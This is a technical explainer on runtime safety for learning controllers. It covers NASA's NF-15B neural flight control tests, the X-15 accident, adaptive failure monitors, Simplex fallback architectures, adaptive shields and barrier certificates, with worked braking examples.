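In the 2000s, NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center in California tested whether a neural network could keep a damaged aircraft controllable. The design combined limits on the network, a check on how fast its commands changed, and a conventional controller that never learned. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, describes the aircraft, a heavily modified F-15 with canards, which are small extra control surfaces ahead of the wings. A quadruple-redundant computer ran the flight controls. The network ran on a single separate processor, which kept the hardware and software simpler but left the network without a backup.

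A *reference model* translated the pilot's stick movements into the motion that an aircraft with good handling would make. A research controller calculated the surface movements needed and corrected errors. The conventional controller took over only if a safety monitor or the pilot disconnected the network. The network then added a command of its own, a weighted sum of signals such as the pitch error and the angle of attack. Every 0.0125 seconds it changed its weights *W* by

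Δ*W* = −*G*(*UB* + *L*|*U*|*W*)Δ*t*

Here *U* is the controller's error signal, *B* the network's inputs, *G* the speed of learning, *L* a damping factor that restrains the weights, and Δ*t* the time step.

Bosworth describes two limits on the learning in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*. Each weight had a permitted range, and *dead zones* removed small errors before they reached the learning rule. Engineers flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator with no failure present and set each dead zone at 120 per cent of the errors they observed.

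The engineers worried most about a *hardover*, a rapid and sustained command that drives a control surface to one side. The pilot required that disconnecting the network never change the acceleration by more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways. The first safety monitor compared quantities such as acceleration and angle of attack with fixed limits, and returned the aircraft to conventional control if any went outside them. In a simulated pitch hardover, the monitor acted at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. In a simulated roll hardover, the monitor did not act because the sideways acceleration never reached the limit, although the engineers judged the motion unacceptable.

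Larson and colleagues therefore added a *floating limiter*, which checks the network's command instead of waiting for its effect on the aircraft.

1. The flight computer places a window around the command. Inside the window, the command may change as fast as the surfaces can move.
2. The window drifts towards the command, but more slowly than the command can move.
3. If the command continues in one direction, it reaches the edge of the window. The computer then holds it to the drift rate, starts a timer and sends the network a signal to stop learning.
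4. If this lasts for 0.1 seconds in pitch, or 0.25 seconds in roll or yaw, the computer disconnects the network and returns to conventional control.

In the same simulated pitch hardover, the limiter kept the peak to about 2.3 g. The engineers also inserted hardovers at half-second intervals throughout simulated manoeuvres, which meant 40 runs for a 20-second manoeuvre. They generally flew only conditions where the airframe load stayed within 80 per cent of its design limit.

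With a window tight enough for a healthy aircraft, the limiter could have disconnected the network just as the network began to compensate for damage. The engineers therefore gave the window one drift rate before a failure, another for the three seconds after it and a third from then on. The rates depended on the type and size of the failure. The engineers could set this schedule because they introduced the failures themselves, but they could not do the same for an unforeseen failure. Even with the schedule, the limiter sometimes disconnected the network almost at once in simulations of the largest failures.

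In one series of flights, engineers made the aircraft less stable by reversing the canards' normal response to the angle of attack, more strongly at each step. Bosworth measured two margins. The *phase margin* is the extra lag, measured as an angle, that a control loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. The *gain margin* here is how much of its strength the loop can lose before the same happens, converted to a percentage in the table.

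| Canard setting (normal = 1) | Phase margin, no learning | Phase margin, learning | Tolerable loss of gain, no learning | Tolerable loss of gain, learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 47° | 47° | 46% | 52% |
| −1.0 | 41° | 47° | 30% | 53% |
| −1.25 | 28° | 41° | 25% | 41% |
| −1.5 | 17° | 46° | 18% | 44% |
| −1.75 | 12° | not flown | 7% | not flown |

Learning restored most of the lost stability, but the weights did not settle. The figures in the table were calculated as if the weights stayed at their average values. When the pilot repeated a sweep of increasingly fast stick movements at the −1.5 setting, the weights kept changing and one reached its limit. The aircraft followed the reference model more closely, but the rising gain reduced the margin against fast oscillations and could eventually have made the structure vibrate. The system did not measure that margin, and a monitor that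 measured only tracking error would have shown an improvement.

Bosworth also plotted four of the weights against the severity of the failure, and only one changed clearly in proportion to it. The amount of adaptation can therefore indicate damage, but engineers need tests with known failures to find out which learned values indicate it.

The results were less favourable when engineers froze the left stabilator, one of the two tail surfaces that provide most of the pitch and roll control. With this failure, pulling the stick back produced more roll than pitch. In *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report two pilots' ratings of the aircraft in formation flight, where lower numbers are better. Without the network, one pilot first rated the damaged aircraft 6 and 5 for the two parts of the task, but later rated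 it 3 for both. The pilot had learned to fly the damaged aircraft, which left less room for the network to help and changed the stick movements from which it learned.

With the network on, pitch control generally improved, and in one case the unwanted roll fell by about 30 per cent. But the ratings did not improve consistently. In two of the three failure settings, the second pilot gave roll control a 7 because the pilot's own corrections set the aircraft rocking. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced this largely to a weight that fed roll signals into the pitch controls. Another weight could have offset it but barely changed, because the dead zone removed all the roll errors during the rocking. A smaller dead zone would have let the network respond, but the network would also have learned more from noise.

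Bosworth reports in *F-15 IFCS*, a set of project slides, that turbulence and measurement noise did not harm the learning, and that the only safety disconnections in flight followed very aggressive pilot inputs. The evidence that the limiter could contain a faulty network therefore comes from simulation.

### The X-15 accident of 1967

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams died when the third X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, broke up over California. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the only aerospace flight accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

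The X-15 climbed to altitudes where its tail surfaces had almost no effect, then returned to denser air where they were powerful. Its adaptive controller adjusted the *gain*, which determines how strongly the surfaces respond to an error. It raised the gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, on the verge of instability, then kept the oscillation below a set size. NASA found that this gave nearly constant handling in very different conditions, without detailed prior knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics. But pilot commands could reduce the gain at bad moments, and the gain sometimes rose above the critical value and made the aircraft's motions grow.

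Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstructed the flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, the motor of an experiment on the wing began to arc and disturbed the electrical system for almost three minutes. Warning lights came on, and the aircraft started to drift slowly to the right. Ground controllers repeatedly told Adams that the heading was good. Just under four minutes after launch, Adams reported a spin. The aircraft came out of it half a minute later in a steep inverted dive. Seven seconds after that, the adaptive controller began to swing the control surfaces between their limits at full speed, and the aircraft broke up 17 seconds later.

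Accounts differ on why Adams lost control. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that the original investigation blamed technical problems that added to his workload. The investigation listed vertigo as a contributing factor because nothing else seemed to explain why Adams missed the drift. NASA (2015) suggested that electrical irregularities made the instruments unreliable and may have disoriented him.

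Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected Adams during the climb or the experiments. They emphasised the untested experimental equipment, ground control's failure to abort the flight, and a display that used one instrument in two modes. Adams's control movements were consistent with the mode that was not selected. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) used reconstructed flight data and simulation, and also concluded that the electrical, control and instrument failures strongly influenced the pilot's decisions.

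Another explanation assigns the adaptive controller a larger role in the loss of control itself. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated a sudden 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface, which they thought the electrical disturbance could have caused. The controller's gains could not compensate for the loss, and the simulated aircraft drifted, left its planned path, spun and developed the oscillation. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive rocking of the wings early in the flight or the recovery from the spin. It shows that such a loss of effectiveness could have led to a similar crash, but not that the loss occurred. The account of Barshi and colleagues has better support because it draws on telemetry from the flight, including the controller's gains.

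In both accounts, the electrical disturbance came first and the adaptive controller later prevented a recovery. Barshi and colleagues concluded that loads from the oscillation destroyed the aircraft. They thought Adams would probably have prevented the oscillation if he had disconnected the controller when switching to manual control, as procedure required. A pilot under such a heavy workload is a poor safeguard against a failure that takes 17 seconds. The F-15's automatic limiter would have been faster, but it might also have missed this failure, because its timer responded to commands that persisted in one direction and the X-15's surfaces kept reversing.

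### A monitor that learns from outcomes

*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) studied monitors for robot arms whose controllers are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The controller does not learn while it works, but its operators update it or give it new tasks, and the lighting, objects and cameras around it change. The monitor reads the controller's internal activations and produces a risk score several times during each attempt at a task. After the attempt, the monitor receives a single label, success or failure.

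The researchers first train a small network on normal attempts. After deployment only its last layer, a list θ of 130 weights, continues to learn. After attempt *e*, the monitor chooses the θ that minimises

Σ ρᵉ⁻ᵏ *E*ₖ(θ) + *a*‖θ − θ̄‖², summed over all attempts *k* so far

- *E*ₖ is the mean squared difference between the risk scores in attempt *k* and its outcome, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success.
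- ρ, set at 0.999, makes older attempts count slightly less.
- θ̄ is the original last layer, and *a* determines how strongly the new one stays close to it. This anchor keeps the monitor from changing much before it has seen many outcomes.

A separate rule adjusts the alarm threshold only after successes. For a target false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, the threshold rises by 0.045 after a false alarm and falls by 0.005 after a success without an alarm. When Jadhav and colleagues also adjusted the threshold after failures, correct alarms raised it as if they were false. The monitor came to treat failures as normal, and on one set of tasks the share it flagged fell from 94 to 29 per cent.

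The researchers compared monitors by calculating the probability that a failed attempt reaches a higher risk score than a successful attempt at the same task. Guessing gives 0.5. In simulations with dimmer light, recoloured objects, a moved camera or a worn gripper, the learning monitor beat an identical frozen one by 0.02 to 0.05 on four of five test sets, with no clear difference on the fifth. The gains were larger on 434 recorded runs of real robot arms, in which the task or controller version switched without warning.

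| Monitor | Average score after a switch |
|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.536 |
| Reset at the true moment of the switch, then trained on the new runs | 0.613 |
| Retrained on all past runs after every 20 runs | 0.625 |
| Last layer updated after every run | 0.656 |

The learning monitor did no better than the frozen one in the first ten runs after a switch, when both scored 0.53. In runs 21 to 30, the learning monitor scored 0.71 and the frozen one scored 0.51. A learning monitor like this one therefore offers little protection against the first few failures after a change, which may be the ones that matter most.

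Learning also lowered the monitor's score when nothing had changed. On the real runs before any switch, the learning monitor scored 0.56 and the frozen one 0.62. In simulation the difference ranged from zero to 0.038. The updates added mostly noise because they relied on few outcomes from a task the monitor had already learned.

Resetting did worse than continuous learning, even with perfect knowledge of when the change happened. Returning the last layer to its original weights at each true change lowered the score by 0.02 to 0.09 on the five simulated test sets and by 0.03 on the real runs, possibly because a reset discards what the monitor learned about failure under one condition, much of which still holds under the next. These comparisons were exploratory, since the researchers planned them after seeing the main results. They do not contradict the case for restarting a CUSUM or an e-process,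 because restarting discards old evidence about whether a change has occurred but keeps the model of normal behaviour.

The false-alarm rate stayed near 10 per cent, except that it rose to between 19 and 37 per cent when the lighting and the objects changed together. The real-robot results come from replayed recordings, with too few runs to measure false alarms at the 10 per cent target.

*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) improves a monitor for driving software between operating periods. A search program finds simulated traffic situations in which the monitor predicts collisions wrongly, adds them to the training data and retrains the monitor. The monitor can learn from simulated crashes, which hurt nobody, and engineers can test each version before release. But the monitor can learn only about dangers that the simulator can produce.

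Learning from real outcomes is harder when an alarm stops the robot, because nobody sees whether the attempt would have failed, so the monitor gets no label for that alarm. Jadhav and colleagues imitated this by stopping half of the attempts that raised an alarm, and the simulated scores hardly changed. They did not test a robot that stops at every alarm. In that case, the monitor would get no labels showing that an alarm was false, and the threshold could only fall.

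## Deciding what happens after an alarm

An alarm prevents harm only if a person or system acts on it. In *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) compared several responses to a change in the images that reach a classifier. When the monitor only raised alarms, the first alarm came 16 to 28 steps after a change, depending on the images. The classifier kept making too many errors after the alarm because nothing corrected or replaced it.

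The table lists the main responses, with the delivery van as the example.

| Response | What the van does | What the response depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Records a small braking residual for the next service | The harm can wait until someone reads the log |
| Slow down | Drives at no more than 15 km/h | The danger falls with speed |
| Restrict actions | Refuses steep roads and heavy loads | Engineers know which actions have become dangerous |
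| Stop | Pulls over and parks | A stationary van is safe there, and it can still brake |
| Switch controller | Uses a fixed braking program instead of the learned one | The fixed program works on the hardware as it now is |
| Call a human | Hands over to a remote operator | The operator has enough time, information and control |

Slowing down helps more than it might seem to, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At half its original speed, a van with only a quarter of its braking force can stop in the same distance as it would from its original speed with full braking force. Calling a human helps little when a failure unfolds in seconds, as on the X-15.

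Stopping suits a robot arm because an arm that halts and locks its joints normally harms nobody, although it can keep a person trapped. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air because its wings hold it up only while it moves. Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues suggest a different response for each kind of vehicle in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*. A car pulls over and stops, a drone flies to the closest emergency landing site, and a group of fixed-wing aircraft flies in circles that do not intersect until people intervene. Somebody still has to plan the aircraft's landing before the fuel runs out.

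### The Simplex architecture

When a machine cannot just stop, it can switch to a simpler controller. Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, calls this principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and explains it with a sorting program. In the example, engineers can verify a slow sorting method but not a fast one. A small verified layer lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. The layer then checks that the result is in order and runs the slow method if the result is wrong or late, so the output is correct whether a program or a person does the fast sorting.

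A control command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. Sha's *Simplex architecture* checks only whether the machine could still recover after carrying it out. It has three parts:

- The *advanced controller* performs well, but nobody has verified it. It may be a neural network that is still learning.
- The *baseline controller* is simple and verified. It serves as the fallback.
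- The *decision module* examines each command from the advanced controller and decides which of the two controls the machine.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an in-service example. Its normal flight controller is complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws Boeing developed for the 747, which airlines had relied on for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in states that the secondary one can stabilise. NASA's F-15 followed a similar pattern, but its limiter checked how fast the network's command changed, not which states the aircraft could reach.

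The *recoverable region* *R* contains the states from which the baseline controller can keep the machine in the safe set *S*. It has two properties:

*R* ⊆ *S*, and *f*(*x*, *b*(*x*)) ∈ *R* for every state *x* in *R*

Here *b*(*x*) is the baseline controller's command in state *x*, and *f* is a model that gives the state at the next check. The first property excludes harm, and the second means that the baseline controller keeps the system in the region once it is inside.

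Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, state the switching rule as a condition on where the machine could be by the next check. The decision module allows the advanced controller's command *u* only if

Reach(*x*, *u*) ⊆ *R*

where Reach(*x*, *u*) is the set of all states that the command could lead to from *x* by then. Otherwise the baseline controller acts.

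For a vehicle whose baseline controller simply brakes as hard as it can, the rule becomes a formula. If the van moves at speed *v*, the advanced controller wants to accelerate at rate *A* until the next check *T* seconds later, and full braking slows the van at rate *B*, the gap *d* to a stationary obstacle must satisfy

*vT* + *AT*²/2 + (*v* + *AT*)²/(2*B*) ≤ *d*

The first two terms are the distance the van covers before the next check, and the third is the braking distance from its new speed. At 30 km/h, with *A* = 2 m/s², *T* = 0.1 seconds and *B* = 5 m/s², the left side is 8.1 metres. The decision module therefore lets the van accelerate if the gap is 9 metres. If the gap is 8 metres, it applies the brakes, and the van stops after 6.9 metres.

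Safety at every check follows by induction:

1. The machine starts in *R*.
2. Suppose that it is in *R* at some check. If the decision module allows the advanced command, the switching rule ensures that the machine is still in *R* at the next check. If the baseline controller acts instead, the second property of *R* ensures the same.
3. The machine is therefore in *R* at every check, and *R* lies within the safe set.

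To cover the moments between checks, the prediction has to include the states the machine passes through on the way.

This argument does not depend on how the advanced controller works or fails. A programming error, a badly learned weight and an attacker's interference all reach the machine as a command, and the decision module treats them alike. This is an advantage for an adaptive system, because nobody can list all its possible faults. The logic is also sound. Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, formalised the architecture in a proof assistant, allowed the controller to be a black-box AI, and illustrated the result on an automatic braking system.

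The argument assumes that the model *f* is right, that the decision module knows the true state *x*, and that the baseline controller works. When the state was wrong on Flight 72, the computers pushed the nose down to escape a stall that existed only in the data. Sha adds that the simple part must be protected from corruption by faults in the complex software, run on time, and function despite every fault in "a given fault model". A list of failures is therefore still necessary for the machine and the fallback, but not for the advanced controller.

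### When the brakes weaken

Suppose the van's brakes lose half their force, so that full braking slows it at only 2.5 m/s². This weakens the fallback and shrinks the recoverable region, because the van now needs 13.9 metres to stop from 30 km/h. The decision module still calculates with 5 m/s², so it may let the van come within 8 metres of an obstacle before handing over to the baseline controller. The controller then brakes as hard as it can, but the van hits the obstacle at about 20 km/h, even though all the software has worked as designed.

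Detecting the fault immediately would not always help. A van travelling at 30 km/h with a gap of 10 metres was inside the old region but is outside the new one, and it can no longer stop in time. The decision module could have prevented this only by keeping a margin beforehand. If it had always assumed half-strength brakes, it would have kept twice the braking distance on every trip, which might make the van nearly useless on a busy street.

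Separate hardware can help with some faults. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) argues that a safety case for such a design must examine the sensors, power supply, processors and failure modes that its parts share, and show that the decision module detects hazards early enough. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that copies of the same component remain vulnerable to shared design faults, and that using different algorithms or sensors reduces this risk. But different software cannot add braking force. A second brake circuit would help after a burst line but not on ice, which makes both circuits ineffective.

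### Newer ways to find the recoverable region

Several later designs drop one of the assumptions or make the region less cautious. Sheikhi and colleagues removed the need to verify the baseline controller. Their *Black-Box Simplex* checks a complete plan at every step:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The baseline controller extends it into a sequence that should end somewhere the machine can remain, such as parked at the roadside.
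3. The decision module simulates the sequence or, if the outcome is uncertain, calculates all the states it could lead to. If all of them are safe, the module stores the sequence and carries out its first command.
4. If the sequence fails the check, or the calculation takes too long, the module continues with the sequence it stored earlier.

The machine therefore always has a checked plan, even if both controllers are faulty. In a simulation, 15 F-16 aircraft had to cross a circle at the same time. Neural networks alone steered two of them into a collision, while the checked version kept all the aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart. The proof holds only if the machine starts with a safe plan, the decision module is correct and the model of the machine is accurate. If the van's brakes weaken, for example, it can no longer stop as quickly as its stored plan requires.

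Methods for verifying a baseline controller usually overestimate where the machine could go, so the region they prove safe is too small and the system switches to the baseline controller needlessly. Maderbacher and colleagues wrote a program that enlarges this region during use. When the advanced controller proposes a command that leads outside the region, the program works out where the baseline controller would take the machine from the new states. If the machine would return to the region without passing through an unsafe state, the program adds the new states to the region. If not, it can search for a *patch*, a short series of commands that leads back.

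Maderbacher and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a racing car, using simplified versions of two Formula 1 tracks. The ordinary switching check took about 10 milliseconds and each extension took less than a second. The first lap needed many extensions, but later laps needed only about 40 each. Searching for patches was much slower, taking four hours for ten simulated laps on one track and 18 on the other. They therefore recommend doing this work in a simulator before deployment. Every extension relies on the given model of the car, and the region only ever grows, even though it should shrink if the brakes weaken.

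*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that does let the region vary with conditions. Before deployment, engineers calculate regions for several baseline controllers under different conditions. During operation, the decision module assembles the region that fits the current conditions and can switch between baseline controllers. On a path-following robot, its decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the control cycle. The architecture kept the robot safe when the researchers injected faults. Engineers could in principle prepare regions for weak brakes in this way, but they would have to anticipate the condition, and the van would have to recognise it in time.

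### Learning the braking force during use

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, wrote the proof before deployment but left some quantities in it open. A *shield* here is a decision module and fallback that override unsafe commands. In one illustration, a train's actual acceleration *a* depends on the commanded acceleration *u* through two unknown numbers:

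*a* = θ*u* + φ

The shield starts with cautious limits, a lowest possible value θ_low and a highest possible value φ_high. If the strongest braking command is *B*, the train is certain to slow at a rate of at least

θ_low × *B* − φ_high

Suppose the van uses this shield with *B* = 5 m/s² and initial limits of 0.5 for θ and 0.5 m/s² for φ. The guaranteed slowing is 2 m/s², and the van needs 17.4 metres to stop from 30 km/h. If measurements later narrow the limits to 0.9 for θ and 0.1 m/s² for φ, the guaranteed slowing rises to 4.4 m/s² and 7.9 metres are enough.

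Each measurement contains noise, so each new limit has a small chance of being wrong. The shield deducts that chance from a *safety budget* ε, the total probability of failure that the builder accepts. When the budget runs out, the shield keeps its current limits. Averaging *n* measurements of the same quantity divides the margin for noise by √*n*. The part of the software that chooses which measurements to combine has no access to their values, because it could otherwise pick the favourable ones. Feng and colleagues proved that, under these rules, the system stays safe throughout with a probability of at least 1 − ε, provided the environment matches the specification.

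They tested shields in simulation on trains, a robot that had to find a bridge at night, and an aircraft avoiding another. Without a shield, the learning agents crashed on average between 94 and 987 times during training. With either a fixed or an adaptive shield, they never crashed. Agents performed better with an adaptive shield than with a fixed one. On tracks of unknown slope, they scored 9.1 with the adaptive shield, 5.8 with the fixed shield, and about 10 with none.

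The proof treats θ and φ as constants, and the shield never loosens its limits. If the van's brakes lose half their force after learning has narrowed those limits, the shield still assumes a stopping distance of 7.9 metres, but the van now needs about 14. Without that learning, the shield would have kept its first, cautious limits and allowed 17.4 metres, which would still have been enough.

The framework partly solves this problem. It can handle a quantity that varies from place to place, such as the slope of a track, if the designer states how fast it can change. The limit then loosens as the train moves away from its last measurement. A designer could perhaps treat brake wear the same way, with a limit that loosens over time, but this would not work for a burst brake line, which has no maximum rate of change.

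### Handing control back

In the traditional Simplex architecture, once the baseline controller takes over, it keeps control permanently. That is safe, but a van that braked for one bad command would never finish its round. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues) proposes two conditions for returning control. The decision module can simulate the advanced controller for a number of steps and hand back control if no new switch would occur. More simply, it can wait until the machine is a set distance inside the switching boundary. Neither condition weakens the safety argument, because the module still checks every command after the return.

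While the baseline controller is in charge, the neural network keeps proposing commands. The machine does not carry them out, but a training program penalises those that would have taken it out of the recoverable region. Phan and colleagues tested this penalty during the initial training of networks that balanced a pendulum. When the program instead replaced each bad command with a safe one and trained on the replacement, the networks gave an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs. With the penalty, they gave none, so a network needs to learn from its own mistakes as well as from corrections.

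Returning control too readily can make the machine alternate rapidly between controllers. In one of Maderbacher and colleagues' simulations, an advanced controller kept filling a pair of water tanks. The baseline controller closed the valve just before they would have overflowed, the advanced controller reopened it, and the cycle repeated with the tanks nearly full. Jäger and colleagues warn that a similar effect in *safety filters*, which correct each unsafe command as little as possible, causes jerky control and wears out actuators. On the van, such wear would shrink the recoverable region.

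The usual protection is a minimum time between switches. For the van, it should apply only to the return of control, because a delay in switching to the fallback could cause a collision. Another option is to blend the two controllers' commands and gradually shift the weight towards the baseline controller near the boundary. This gives smoother control but is harder to verify, because the commands can cancel each other out. For example, if one controller steers left around a pedestrian and the other steers right, the blended command can send the van straight towards the pedestrian.

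Phan and colleagues' return conditions also do not address hardware faults. Once the van with weak brakes has stopped, it is far inside the region that the decision module calculates, and a simulation that assumes the original braking force predicts no trouble, so the module would return control while the brakes are still weak. The module needs separate evidence that the cause of the alarm is gone.

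### Checking that the system has recovered

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* tested the value of such evidence for image classifiers. Lamaakal and colleagues' controller could do nothing, recalibrate the classifier's confidence, adapt the classifier to recent images, request true labels, retrain it, restore an earlier version, or hand cases to a person. It estimated the kind of change from drift signals, such as how unusual the images were and how uncertain the classifier was, then chose the response with the best expected balance of benefits and drawbacks.

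The full version also had a *risk certificate*, an upper limit *U* on the recent error rate:

*U* = *R̂* + √[ln(π²*n*²/6δ) / 2*n*]

Here *R̂* is the error rate in a random sample of *n* recent cases with true labels, and δ is the permitted chance that the limit is wrong at that step. If *U* was at most 20 per cent, the classifier kept working and the controller could make only corrections that used few resources. Otherwise the controller handed cases over and scheduled either retraining or a return to an earlier version.

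The researchers used tissue images from different hospitals (Camelyon17), pictures in different styles (DomainNet) and small photographs with artificial changes (SyntheticDrift-CIFAR). The table shows how often the error rate exceeded the 20 per cent limit.

| Method | Camelyon17 | DomainNet | SyntheticDrift-CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 46 | 63 | 52 |
| Decline uncertain cases | 14 | 27 | 19 |
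| Retrain on a fixed schedule | 9 | 14 | 10 |
| Adapt at every step | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Controller without certificate | 7 | 11 | 8 |
| Controller with certificate | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Removing the certificate raised the number of violations from 0 to 7 on one dataset and from 0 to 8 on another. Lamaakal and colleagues explain that drift signals alone can wrongly indicate a recovery while the error rate is still high. The controller's own actions could cause this. One of its responses adjusts the classifier to make its answers more confident, and confidence is also one of the drift signals, so this response can return that signal to normal without improving the answers.

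The explanation is convincing, but the exact counts deserve little weight. The paper defines a violation as any step at which the error rate exceeds the limit, and the recovery time as the number of steps until the rate falls back within it. A run without violations should have a recovery time of zero, yet the paper reports no violations and a recovery time of 62 steps for the full controller on Camelyon17.

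The certificate also requires many labels. With the formula and the paper's settings, certifying the classifier at the first step takes about 180 labelled cases without an error, and certifying it at the thousandth takes about 370. The controller requests at most 64 labels at a time, and each arrives 50 steps later. People have to handle the cases until enough labels have arrived. The sample must also be random, as in the method of Zhang and colleagues.

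For the van, measured low-speed test stops in a yard with nobody nearby serve the same purpose as fresh labels. If they show that the brakes have regained their force, the learned controller can take over again. If the brakes are still weak, engineers can calculate a new recoverable region from the measurements or keep the van off the road.

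## Why a detected change does not mean the system was safe throughout

Even if a monitor correctly detects a change and hands control to a sound fallback, harm can occur before the fallback acts, as it did on Qantas flight 72. Whether a system stays safe depends on how long this delay lasts and how much safety margin the system has when the delay begins.

### The time budget

Three periods have to fit between the change and the moment when harm would occur:

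detection delay + switching time + fallback response ≤ time available

The detection delay ends with the alarm, the switching time ends when the fallback has control, and the fallback response ends when the system is out of danger. The *last preventable moment* is the latest time the fallback can take control and still prevent the harm. At that moment, the system is on the edge of its recoverable region.

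Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary lorry when a fault in its learned controller stops it from braking. If the fault shifts a residual by one standard deviation, the CUSUM test described earlier raises the alarm after 0.76 seconds on average, during which the car travels 11.4 metres. Switching to the fallback takes another 0.2 seconds, or 3 metres. The fallback then brakes at 6 m/s² and needs 15²/(2 × 6) = 18.75 metres to stop the car.

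| Case | Detection | Switching | Braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of one standard deviation, full brakes | 11.4 m | 3 m | 18.75 m | 33 m |
| Same shift, brakes at half strength | 11.4 m | 3 m | 37.5 m | 52 m |
| Half the shift, full brakes | 45.6 m | 3 m | 18.75 m | 67 m |
| Half the shift, brakes at half strength | 45.6 m | 3 m | 37.5 m | 86 m |

If the lorry is 40 metres away when the fault occurs, the car in the first row stops with about 7 metres to spare. With half-strength brakes, it hits the lorry at about 30 km/h. With half the shift, it hits the lorry at full speed before any alarm, although its brakes work perfectly. Halving the shift adds more distance than halving the braking force because it quadruples the detection delay. Halving the car's speed would reduce the total distance in the first row from 33 to 12 metres.

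These totals use the mean detection delay, and roughly four in ten changes of this size take longer than the mean to detect. With independent, normally distributed readings, about one change in 20 takes more than 1.2 seconds to detect, and about one in 100 takes more than 1.5 seconds. A delay of 1.5 seconds raises the first total to 44 metres. The delay has no upper limit, because noise can by chance hide the signal for any length of time. Lorden's worst-case mean delay is not such a limit, because it is still an average over the readings that follow the change.

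The fallback may also take longer than a simple stop. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, points out that stopping at once can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load. A robot carrying a load may first have to put it down, so the last moment at which harm can be prevented comes earlier.

### What a barrier certificate promises

A *barrier certificate* limits the probability that a system will ever leave its safe set. It is a function *B* that assigns a number to every state *x* and meets three conditions:

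- *B*(*x*) is never negative.
- *B*(*x*) is at least 1 everywhere outside the safe set.
- From any state in the safe set, the expected value of *B* at the next step is no higher than its present value.

The system can leave the safe set only if *B* rises to 1, and on average *B* does not rise. The probability that a system starting in state *x*₀ ever leaves the safe set is therefore at most *B*(*x*₀), by the same argument as for Ville's inequality.

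Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, give an example that a reader can check by hand. At each step, a number *x* changes to

(0.5 + 1.5ξ) *x* (1 − *x*²)

where ξ is a random number between −1 and 1. The safe set contains all values between −1 and 1, and the certificate is *B*(*x*) = *x*². The average of (0.5 + 1.5ξ)² is exactly 1, so the expected next value of *B* is *x*²(1 − *x*²)², which is never more than *x*². From *x* = 0.3, the certificate limits the probability of ever leaving to 9 per cent. The true probability is zero, because the next value of *x* can never be further than about 0.77 from zero. A valid certificate can thus greatly overstate the danger.

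A robot arm is too complicated for a hand-written certificate, so a neural network learns one from recorded runs. Its designers can build the first two conditions into the network. The third may fail in states that the training missed, or after the surroundings change. Cao, Wu and colleagues test this condition during operation with a betting score:

*M*ₜ₊₁ = *M*ₜ × [1 + λₜ(*B*(*x*ₜ₊₁) − *B*(*x*ₜ))], with *M*₀ = 1

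This is the betting test described earlier, applied to rises in *B* with a stake of λₜ. If the certificate's third condition holds, the score is an e-process, so an alarm threshold of 1/α keeps the chance of a false alarm during the run at or below α. The stake increases when *B* has recently been rising steadily and drops to zero when recent falls outweigh the rises.

### How a valid test can stay silent during harm

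In the simplest version of the test, which Cao, Wu and colleagues call direct monitoring, the stake is always 1/*B*(*x*ₜ). The score is then *B*(*x*ₜ)/*B*(*x*₀), and the alarm comes when

*B*(*x*ₜ) ≥ *B*(*x*₀)/α

Suppose the barrier value starts at 0.1 and α is 0.05. The alarm comes only when the value reaches 2, but the system may already have left the safe set when the value reached 1. The test is still valid, because the certificate allowed a 10 per cent chance of leaving, so one exit is not strong enough evidence that the certificate is wrong.

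A better betting strategy cannot remove this problem. If the certificate is correct and the system leaves the safe set in 10 per cent of runs, a test with a 5 per cent limit on false alarms can raise an alarm in at most 5 per cent of all runs. At least half of the exits must therefore happen without an alarm. Cao, Wu and colleagues say that their monitor tests for evidence against the certificate and does not predict every exit.

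An alarm can also come when the system is in no danger. In one simulation, a disturbance invalidated a certificate from step 100. The monitor raised an alarm in 47 per cent of a million runs, but no run left the safe set. In another simulation, a neural network controlled an oscillating system whose learned certificate was wrong from the start. Without intervention, 43 per cent of runs left the safe set. Stopping the system at the alarm reduced this to 23 per cent, so more than half of the exits still occurred.

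### Stopping a simulated robot arm

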